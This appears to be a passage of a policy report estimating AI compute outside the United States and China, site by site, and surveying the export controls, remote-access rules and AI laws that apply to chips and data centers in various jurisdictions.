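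A separate estimate by IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur suggests that the official total for 2025 may be a little high. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that they project 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026. Growth of 87.9% implies 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, or about 1.4 million H100e if that figure also measures 16-bit speed. Both totals overstate China's compute if some owners report the starred speeds on Nvidia's data sheets, which assume sparsity.

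Other official numbers are easy to mistake for the AI total. In November 2026, the head of the National Data Administration put China's total computing power at over 3.1 million PFLOPS, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc tăng cường tự chủ trong ngành công nghiệp điện toán* (2026). That figure appears to include ordinary computing, so treating it all as AI compute would overstate September's AI total by about a fifth. Global Times gives a much smaller figure, 110,000 PFLOPS, for the capacity that one national government platform could assign to users at the end of 2025. The rest of China's capacity wasn't necessarily idle.

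The government also says that 52 Chinese computing centers each had more than 10,000 AI chips by September 2026, according to 24 Chasa. Epoch's data center database listed three Chinese sites that month. Many of the 52 centers may be too small to be included in the database, but together they would have more than 520,000 chips, far more than the database lists for China.

China's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, according to Exame. That converts to about 9.9 million H100e, less than chip companies sold worldwide in the first half of 2026.

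## Where is the compute outside the United States and China?

About 18 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, if the customs estimates are right. Epoch AI puts 72 percent in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 5.6 million of the 31 million H100 equivalents sold by mid-2026. Europe has perhaps 5 percent of the world total. The largest known site outside the two countries is in Malaysia, though about half of its estimated compute is in buildings that Epoch assumes opened on schedule. The best-known project in the Gulf had no AI chips running in mid-November 2026.

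Countries outside the United States, China and Europe hold 13 percent of the world's AI compute, compared with Europe's 5 percent. Europe 2031 forecasts that their share will rise to 11 percent by the end of the decade, so the two sources disagree about the current share. Part of the difference is that Europe 2031 measures power, and Chinese chips use more electricity for the same compute, which lowers everyone else's share by about a point. The rest may be because customs records include chips at sites that nobody has located, while Europe 2031 relies largely on announced projects.

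### Europe

*Europe 2031* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 5 percent in 2026, down from the 6 or 7 percent that analysts reported for early 2025. It estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centers at the start of 2026, so Europe's share would be 1.5 GW. Most of this is in the Nordic countries.

The 5 percent is an assumption, and it may already be too high. Europe 2031 lists known European AI data centers of at least 10 MW and expects their capacity to reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026. It also estimates that the world's AI compute is growing about 2.2-fold per year, which would bring the total to 66 GW by then and make Europe's share 3 percent. The list is probably incomplete, and it leaves out ordinary cloud data centers that contain some AI chips, though Europe 2031 expects those to add little.

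*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the European Union's share in 2025 below 5 percent. Europe as a whole could have more, since Norway and the United Kingdom are not in the EU. According to the paper, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Epoch estimates at 818,000 H100e. If Europe had 5 percent of the chips sold by mid-2026, or about 1.5 million H100e, nearly half of its compute would have to be at small or unreported sites.

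The known sites are small, as two in Norway illustrate. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a 42 MW building in Øvrebø that has operated since July 2025 and has the equivalent of about 51,000 H100s. The British cloud company Nscale says it has 30 MW of operating capacity at Glomfjord and could expand to 60 MW. Together, the two sites have less than 5 percent of the 1.5 GW.

A much larger site is under construction at Narvik, in the north of Norway. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, Nscale probably owns the chips for it and Microsoft will probably use them, so the host, owner and user would be in three countries. Hydropower there costs about half as much as electricity in the more expensive parts of Europe. Nothing was running in July 2026, when the first building's cooling equipment looked complete but workers were still installing generators next to it. Epoch expected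 two buildings to be fully operational by the end of the year, with 92 MW and 265,000 H100e. Nscale says the site is designed for 230 MW and plans to add another 290 MW.

The Narvik projection depends on new chips as well as new buildings. It implies 2.9 H100e per kilowatt, against 1.2 at the CoreWeave building. If Nscale filled the two buildings with the same kind of chips that CoreWeave uses, the buildings would hold only about 110,000 H100e.

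In Portugal, Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* lists 33 MW and 32,000 H100e in operation, again with Nscale as the owner and Microsoft as the user. The building was finished in October 2024, but Epoch thinks it probably wasn't used for AI until early 2026, when Nscale's chips arrived. Nscale installed about 12,600 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, which is consistent with Epoch's 32,000 H100e.

Sines has 33 MW running now. Epoch expects a second building to bring the site to 233 MW in September 2027, and the developer plans six buildings with 1.2 GW by 2030. Any total for European capacity therefore depends on which of these figures it includes.

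*Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes the EU's planned network of 19 "AI Factories", meant to give researchers, startups and smaller companies access to computing power. Each would have at most 25,000 H100e. At full size, all 19 together would have 475,000 H100e, less than the Malaysian site may already have.

The EU also wants five larger clusters, called gigafactories. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in building them. A year later, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, nobody had started construction, and the Commission had postponed its formal call for proposals. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by that December.

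Europe 2031 projects that European AI compute will grow tenfold in five years, to almost 21 GW by 2031. France would have 37 percent of it, and Norway and Germany 9 percent each. The projection assumes that companies mostly build what they have announced, and it could be too low if other plans are still secret.

### How Epoch estimated the largest site in Malaysia

DayOne, a data center operator, has two campuses in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the larger one had 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100 equivalents on October 2, 2026. That is about 1.5 percent of the world's AI compute and about 8 percent of the compute outside the United States and China. The site ranked fifth by power in Epoch AI's database until Meta's Prometheus overtook it in late November.

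The evidence varies a good deal from building to building:

| Buildings | Counted from | IT power | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | December 2024 | 50 MW | 34,000 | DayOne's statement |
| 3–6 | January 2026 | 190 MW | 248,000 | Buildings looked complete |
| 7–10 | October 2026 | 233 MW | 302,000 | Expected construction time |

For the first two buildings, Epoch AI relies on a DayOne web page that reported 120 MW in operation in Johor, including 50 MW in these buildings. Epoch takes the date from the oldest archived copy it found, so the buildings may have opened earlier.

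Epoch AI counted the next four buildings because they looked complete on January 22, 2026. About a week later, DayOne reported 390 MW in service in Johor. That figure is useful for checking Epoch's, but it also includes DayOne's Kempas campus and three older buildings at Nusajaya. Epoch leaves out the older buildings because the newer phase was reportedly the first in the region to support large-scale AI. If Epoch's figure of 240 MW for the first six newer buildings is right, DayOne's other capacity in Johor was 150 MW. That is plausible, because this other capacity was about 70 MW at the end of 2024.

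The last four buildings account for 52 percent of the estimated compute. In early April 2026, they looked mostly complete, with some construction continuing around the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish the work and three more to reach full capacity, so it counted the buildings as operational from October 2, though the latest satellite image it lists is from March 27. If the four buildings are not counted as operational, the site has 240 MW and 282,000 H100e.

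DayOne's *Green Malaysia Data Center* gives a combined 390 MW for the company's two Johor campuses, which is less than Epoch's estimate for part of one campus. If that figure is current, the last four buildings were not yet in service. But DayOne reported the same figure in January, so the company may not have updated it.

The type of chip is also uncertain. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips, so it can't infer their type from the owner's purchases. Its figures imply H100s in the first two buildings and about 217,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s in the other eight. If those eight contained H100s instead, the whole site would have about 320,000 H100e, even with every building finished and full.

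Epoch AI also gives a capital cost of $17.9 billion. This doesn't help confirm the size, because Epoch AI calculates the cost by multiplying a site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt.

More capacity is planned in Malaysia. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia*, reports that OpenAI signed a multiyear agreement in September with Firmus, an Australian company, for computing capacity at two planned data centers there, which are to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. A manager at an engineering company told Nikkei Asia that developers had already reserved the palm-covered land around one cluster of construction sites in Johor.

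### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

Some of the compute in Malaysia serves Chinese companies. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has reportedly deployed 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips there. That many chips would fill 500 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, provide about 91,000 H100 equivalents of compute, and need about 75 MW of IT power.

ByteDance's chips may or may not be at Nusajaya. Epoch AI names no user for the site. It assumes the chips there are H100s and B300s rather than B200s, but it could easily be wrong because it doesn't know the owner.

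Chinese customers can generally rent chips abroad legally, so Epoch AI doesn't count this as smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e outside China, eleven times ByteDance's reported deployment in Malaysia. That would be more than a quarter of all the compute outside the United States and China at the end of 2025, if the 18 percent share held then. Some of the rented chips may be in the United States, but Chinese companies could still be among the largest users of AI compute in the rest of the world.

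### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plans in the Gulf. The Emirati company G42 plans a 5 GW complex in Abu Dhabi, and the first part to use AI chips on a large scale is a data center for OpenAI. The *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* from Converge Digest, a news site on computing infrastructure, lists the data center at 1.0 GW.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the site's power as zero on November 18, 2026. Epoch expected the first two buildings to start operating on December 1, with 200 MW and 253,000 H100 equivalents, and the full one-gigawatt site to be ready in January 2028, with about 2 million H100 equivalents.

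The December date is a forecast based on old satellite images. The latest high-resolution one that Epoch AI lists is from November 2025 and shows the two buildings partly constructed. Epoch compared them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was then three to six months further along. The Ajman project has since slipped by more than a year, to December 2026. Work in Abu Dhabi was moving faster, so Epoch thinks both sites will be ready at about the same time. Further delays at either site would not be surprising.

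Chip supply could also slow the project. Epoch AI says reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips per year. The first 253,000 H100e would be about 100,000 Blackwell chips, or one year's allowance. The other 800 MW would need 400,000 chips at two kilowatts each. Newer chips tend to draw more power, so fewer would be needed, though probably still more than 100,000.

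EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business publication, reported around 2025 that the UAE had over 250 MW of operating data centers, with another 500 MW in development. This includes data centers of every kind, so the AI share must have been smaller. Even if all of it had been for AI, it would have been about half Epoch's estimate for Nusajaya.

The available figures for Saudi Arabia are targets. Europe 2031 lists three announced AI projects there totaling 3.5 GW, while EnterpriseAM expected all the country's data centers together to reach 1.3 GW by 2030. Some of the projects may have been announced after that forecast or be planned for after 2030. But if the forecast is roughly right, most of the 3.5 GW won't exist by 2030.

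The war in Iran adds to the uncertainty. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout but could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### Korea, Japan, Australia, India, Canada and Latin America

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. All three have some AI chips in cloud data centers, universities and company server rooms, but nothing comparable to the large American sites.

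Australia may have gained one soon afterward. Globaia's copy of Epoch's data lists a Firmus site in Melbourne with 18,400 Nvidia chips, equivalent to 46,500 H100s, and 41 MW of IT power. A satellite image from May 2026 showed 53 cooling units on the roof, up from 30 the previous October. The building didn't look quite finished, so Epoch allowed another three months and counted the site from August 9. The 53 units could cool more than 18,400 chips, but Epoch counted only the number the company had disclosed. At Nusajaya, where it had no such number, Epoch assumed the buildings were full.

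Announced projects are much larger. Europe 2031 gives the following announcements of at least a gigawatt, besides those in the UAE and Saudi Arabia:

| Country | Announced projects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 3 GW and 1 GW | 4 GW |
| Canada | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Brazil | 1.5 GW and 1 GW | 2.5 GW |

The Gulf projects bring the total to almost 24 GW, close to the 30 GW of AI data centers the world had at the start of 2026. Japan, Australia and Malaysia also have plans for sites of several hundred megawatts each. Europe 2031 doesn't say how much any of these countries operates today, so we can't tell from its list how much they still have to build.

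The 24 GW would still fall short of what Europe 2031 forecasts for the countries outside the United States, China and Europe. It projects 370 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2031, and an 11 percent share of that would be about 41 GW. To reach that, these countries would have to build everything on the list and another 17 GW.

Announced projects often lack dates. When the Federal Reserve charted planned clusters from Epoch's older dataset, many of the smaller ones had no stated year, so its staff added them to the 2030 total.

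### How quickly do plans become data centers?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long it takes to get from project approval to running chips in ten countries. The UAE was fastest, at about 22 months, not counting any delays from the war, and the United States was next, at 24 months. Most of the others took two to three years, and Germany was slowest. These averages have wide error ranges because projects within a country differ so much.

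Individual sites differ at least as much. At Nusajaya, the first two buildings were operating about 18 months after land clearing began. At Narvik, land clearing began no later than July 2023, and nothing was running three years later.

Slow construction affects where companies build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a typical 100 MW data center and found that a one-year delay would cost an American site about $540 million, or more than 5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. They conclude that speed matters most. But electricity comes a fairly close second, which helps explain why Norway, with its cheap hydropower, attracts data centers that take years to build.

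The model also suggests that some countries with little known AI compute could attract much more. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from near the top of the ranking to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The authors advise democracies on how to compete for data centers. They base the model mainly on public data because much of the relevant information is private, and they consider its trends more reliable than any single figure.

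### Which countries have AI chips in the public cloud?

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at Oxford avoided counting unbuilt projects by looking at what cloud companies already offer. Their paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, covers nine leading providers that together hold about 70 percent of the global cloud market. The researchers recorded whether customers could use AI accelerators in each region where these companies have data centers.

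Oxford researchers found AI chips in 132 cloud regions across 33 countries, and nine of those countries had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in the public cloud, and South Africa the only one in Africa, according to ITPro. Deloitte quotes the researchers' institute as saying 34 countries, perhaps from a different version of the count.

The United States had 26 of the 132 cloud regions, or 20 percent, but has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute. Cloud companies place regions near their customers, partly to give them fast connections, while a company training its own models can put most of its chips on a few large campuses.

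The census also leaves out data centers that one company uses only for itself, however large, and smaller cloud companies outside the nine providers. A country missing from the 33 could therefore still have AI chips, and a country on the list could have a large site that the census didn't count.

Deloitte quotes the institute's finding that most of the 33 countries rely on cloud services or chips that a small number of foreign companies control. The largest cloud providers are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and nearly all the accelerators they install in other countries come from American or Chinese designers.

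In a separate review, Richardson and colleagues attribute 48 percent of the investment in data-center projects outside the United States to American companies. They use investment as a stand-in for compute because the number of chips at most sites is unknown. This works reasonably well for a large AI campus, where chips are most of the cost, but less well for an ordinary data center with few AI chips. If the American share of AI compute is also close to 48 percent, American companies run about as much of the compute outside the United States as companies from all other countries combined.

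## Which rules apply to AI chips and data centers in each jurisdiction?

American export controls cover more of the world's AI chips than any other rules. They restrict where companies may send advanced chips and, since November 19, 2026, how much computing power foreign data centers may rent to Chinese companies. No government appears to require owners to register or license a cluster because of its AI compute. The European Union, California, South Korea and China regulate AI developers, but those rules depend on the model or the service, not on where the chips are.

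| Kind of rule | In force in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | US export controls | Anyone who sells, ships or passes on the chips | The chip, its destination and the recipient's headquarters |
| Transfer | Malaysia's export permit | Companies moving American AI chips out of or through Malaysia | The chip and the place |
| Facility | Apparently none based on AI compute | | |
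| Customer | US control on remote access | Chip suppliers and foreign data centers | The chip and the customer's headquarters |
| Model | EU, California, South Korea and China | AI developers and service providers | The model or service |

### American authority over chips made abroad

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The United States claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American export law to a chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that depends on them. Advanced chip factories use American design software and equipment, so the rule covers practically all of their AI chips. A company in Singapore that resells an Nvidia server to a company in Indonesia therefore has to follow American law, even if neither company has an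 office in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces these controls, has extended this authority several times. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same approach to some chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the part that now limits Huawei's output. When the bureau rewrote its AI chip rules in November 2026, it kept applying the foreign direct product rule to AI chips worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

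The bureau rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The main category of controlled chips starts at 4,800, about 30 percent of the H100's TPP. Google's TPU7x and Amazon's Trainium2 are well above that threshold. The H20's TPP is about 2,400, low enough that Nvidia could sell it in China without a license until the US government began requiring one in April 2025.

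The bureau also supervises the factories. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory or packaging company must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise, for example by working for a designer the bureau trusts. The November 2026 rewrite narrowed these options. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers can now count as "authorized" only if they are based in Taiwan or one of two groups of favored countries. This excludes Israeli designers unless the bureau has approved them individually.

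The United States also claims authority over Huawei's chips. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance saying that Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C were probably made in violation of American export rules, so anyone who used them without permission risked penalties. The guidance has little practical effect in China, where companies use these chips openly with their government's encouragement. It matters more elsewhere, because a cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf that installs Ascend chips could lose access to American ones.

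Other chip-exporting governments have narrower rules. Since June 2025, for example, Taiwan has required its companies to get a permit before shipping controlled goods to Huawei.

### The three tiers and their withdrawal

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers:

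- The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally receive chips without a license.
- The bottom tier was China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. They could expect refusals.
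- Everyone else was in the middle tier, with limits on how much compute each country could import.

The basic limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia alone has an estimated 584,000 H100e, nearly twelve times as much. (Data centers that the bureau approved individually would have had separate and larger allowances, so the rule wouldn't necessarily have prevented a site like this one.)

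Companies were supposed to comply by May 15, 2025, and buyers in Malaysia may have been rushing to beat that deadline in April. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes this partly to protests from industry and American allies.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months and required a license to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. But the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) records that the bureau enforced this only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operated. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries where shipments needed a license in practice. The bureau deleted the tiers on November 19, 2026.

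### Which destinations need a license now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced the tiers. It keeps the license requirement for the roughly 40 countries already covered and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under American export law for countries that tolerate evasion.

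American companies are exempt from the license requirement in the five new countries. Microsoft can still send Nvidia chips to its own data center in Johor without a license, but a Malaysian or Japanese company there needs one. The exempt shipments must be reported every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These reports should give the US government a running record of the chips American companies send to these countries, which could make future counts more accurate if officials publish totals.

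The new destination requirement applies to shipments and transfers, so chips already running in Malaysia on November 19 didn't need a license to stay there. Most of the AI compute now in the five countries therefore arrived without this requirement, although the owner may need a license to resell the chips.

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI, and in July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into the export group it uses for close partners. The UAE government, two Emirati AI companies, and certain American AI companies and their local subsidiaries can now receive advanced AI chips without a license. Exports of these chips to anyone else in the UAE require a license.

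Unusually, the two Emirati companies must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their approval. The owner of a data center in Abu Dhabi could therefore count as Emirati in December 2026 and American a few months later, without any chips moving.

### H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse any license to send advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200 doesn't because its TPP is about 40,000.

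The seller must meet many conditions. It must show that the exports won't delay orders from American customers. Its total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export. The seller must also list any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, and the buyer must screen its customers.

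The new policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States before it can go to China, and it may owe a tariff on the way in. In December 2025 the president announced that the government would collect 25 percent on these sales, and a month later he imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips in two narrow ranges. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), one range is 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which closely fits the H200. The other is even narrower and fits the MI325X. Chips for American data centers are exempt, so in practice the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China.

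These are conditions for applying, and the bureau can still say no.

In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the bureau to send Congress a certification 30 days before approving a license to export these chips to China or another country of concern.

### Malaysia's permit and the chip-location bills

Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a Malaysian permit before exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country to another destination. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) reports that companies must also give 30 days' notice before exporting goods that aren't on Malaysia's list of strategic items, which at the time didn't include these chips.

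The permit applies to legitimate exporters as well as smugglers. TrendForce reports that Supermicro's factory in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks per month, and Taiwan's Wiwynn also builds servers there. Malaysia's and China's figures for server trade in 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion. Most of those shipments would have left before the permit existed, so permit records, if the authorities keep them well, could help explain only part of the gap.

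The permit doesn't apply to chips that arrive in Malaysia and stay there. A Malaysian data center can install Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company without exporting anything.

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in both houses in May 2025 to help enforce export controls. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and sellers would have to tell the bureau if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. One possible method is to time a chip's response to a server at a known location, since a chip in Shanghai can't respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur as fast as one in Johor can. Such a system would give the US government something close to a live map of exported chips, which no current rule provides, but it wouldn't cover older chips or those made by Huawei. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before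 its term ends in early January 2027.

### Does any country register large clusters?

The United States briefly came close. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

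- Its machines were in one data center.
- A network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- It had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 1e20 operations per second for training AI.

The order's threshold of 1e20 operations per second equals about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit speed or about 101,000 at 16-bit speed, and the order didn't specify which number format to use. CoreWeave's building in Norway, with an estimated 50,773 H100e, would have just met the threshold at 8-bit speed but reached only about half of it at 16-bit speed.

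In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reporting requirement permanent, with quarterly reports. It had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. If the reporting had continued, the government would now have owners' figures for nearly every site that researchers are measuring from satellite images.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report on their energy use. A 2024 regulation sets out what operators must send to a European database each year, including their IT power, electricity and water use, waste heat and share of renewable energy. The EU publishes totals and keeps the figures for single sites confidential.

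The threshold is low enough to include any sizable AI cluster. At the Norwegian building's ratio of chips to power, 500 kilowatts would supply about 240 B200s, or 600 H100e. But data centers don't have to report how many AI chips they have or what kind. A bank's 5 MW data center full of ordinary servers has to report too, and its entry would look much like that of a 5 MW GPU cluster. The energy rules are therefore not facility rules in the sense used here, though researchers could combine the data with other evidence to put an upper bound on each country's AI compute.

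China requires companies to have a telecommunications license to sell data center services, regardless of how much AI compute they have. Chinese authorities evidently collect some information about AI clusters, since they publish the number of centers with more than 10,000 AI chips, but no published rule seems to require owners to get a license at that size.

Malaysia could become the first country with a true facility rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the requirement will cover only GPUs that are subject to American export controls, so a data center full of less powerful chips might have no GPUs to declare. The government plans to introduce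 a data center bill in Parliament in 2027, so the requirement was not yet law in December 2026.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Export controls traditionally apply to goods. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor receives only the results of its computations, so for years the Bureau of Industry and Security did not apply the controls to cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the American export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies took advantage of this by renting chips abroad on a large scale.

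The November 2026 rule limits this practice. It is formally a transfer rule, because it requires a license to ship or transfer chips, but it works much like a customer rule. A supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China. The rule goes by where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so it also covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company.

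The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's similar figure of 750. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance has reportedly deployed in Malaysia have a combined TPP about 120 times the threshold.

An operator can't get around the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings that work as a single system, or by providing the computing power through a middleman. The license requirement also applies when a company from a permitted country uses a data center to train models for a Chinese company.

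Operators are responsible too. The owner or operator of a foreign data center must get a license if the data center starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must ask data centers how they check their customers, and cannot claim ignorance just because a data center refuses to answer. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so much of this business could continue in December 2026 while operators applied.

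The requirement exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. This could matter a lot for ByteDance, whose main product depends on one. But the exemption wouldn't cover chips that ByteDance also used to train a chatbot.

In the invented example, a Japanese company has a server with eight Nvidia chips in Malaysia and a tenant in Shanghai. Eight chips are far too few for the remote-access control to apply. If the company bought the server today, its supplier would still need a license because the server was going to Malaysia.

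The rule appears not to apply to chips that stay in the United States, because its wording covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia might therefore face fewer restrictions than one that rents them in Johor, unless another rule applies, such as a ban on dealing with that company.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department didn't finalize the proposal before the Biden administration left office. China already requires internet companies to verify customers' real identities for many services, but this requirement isn't specific to AI chips.

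Lawyers disagree about how new the American restriction is. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The bureau now maintains that this rule always covered data centers in third countries if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the compute. Holland & Knight reports that the bureau wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

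The words "for an entity" could mean that. But the bureau had told cloud companies that their services were outside its rules, and the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 text didn't mention rented computing power. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. The bureau seems to have had little reason to want the bill if it already had that authority. Courts may still have to decide whether it does.

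Enforcement will be difficult at first. Malaysia's trade minister told data centers to comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), but his ministry didn't yet know which data centers had Chinese customers. An analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post said companies that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips in their buildings.

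### Rules for AI developers

Model rules mostly apply to developers above a certain amount of training computation:

| Jurisdiction | Law | In force | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | 1e25 FLOP for the strictest duties |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | 1e26 operations |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 1e26 FLOP for safety duties |
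| New York | RAISE Act | Not until January 2027 | 1e26 operations |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Offering a service to the public |

A cluster of 21,500 H100e running at 40 percent of its rated speed would reach the EU's threshold in about a week and the American and Korean thresholds in a little over two months. Even a small cluster can reach a threshold if it runs long enough. For example, a Chinese company that stayed below the American limit by renting just under 12 million TPP abroad could perform about 1.9e25 operations in a year, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

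The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they trained it. A model trained in Norway and never offered in the EU might not be covered. If training took more than 1e25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers also have to document how much computation they used in training, but the Act doesn't require them to say which data center they used.

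California's law requires developers of models trained with more than 1e26 operations to report serious safety incidents and publish information about new models. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law is similar and covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Illinois legislators considered rules for frontier developers in 2026. The state has also regulated employers' use of AI since January, regardless of the model's size.

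China's interim measures cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could carry out a very large training run for its own research without triggering them, while a much smaller chatbot would need approval before release.

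None of these laws gives a chip a fixed legal status. An H100 could train a model covered by the EU's rules one month and run advertising software that no model rule covers the next. To work out how much compute a model rule covers, researchers need to know who uses the chips and for what.

### Who counts as an ally?

Researchers and politicians often talk about the compute of the United States and its allies, but no current rule on AI chips defines who the allies are. One option is to count every country that has a collective-defense treaty with the United States. This includes the other 31 NATO members, as well as Australia, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand. It also includes Brazil and most of the other large countries of South America, which belong to the Rio Treaty of 1947.

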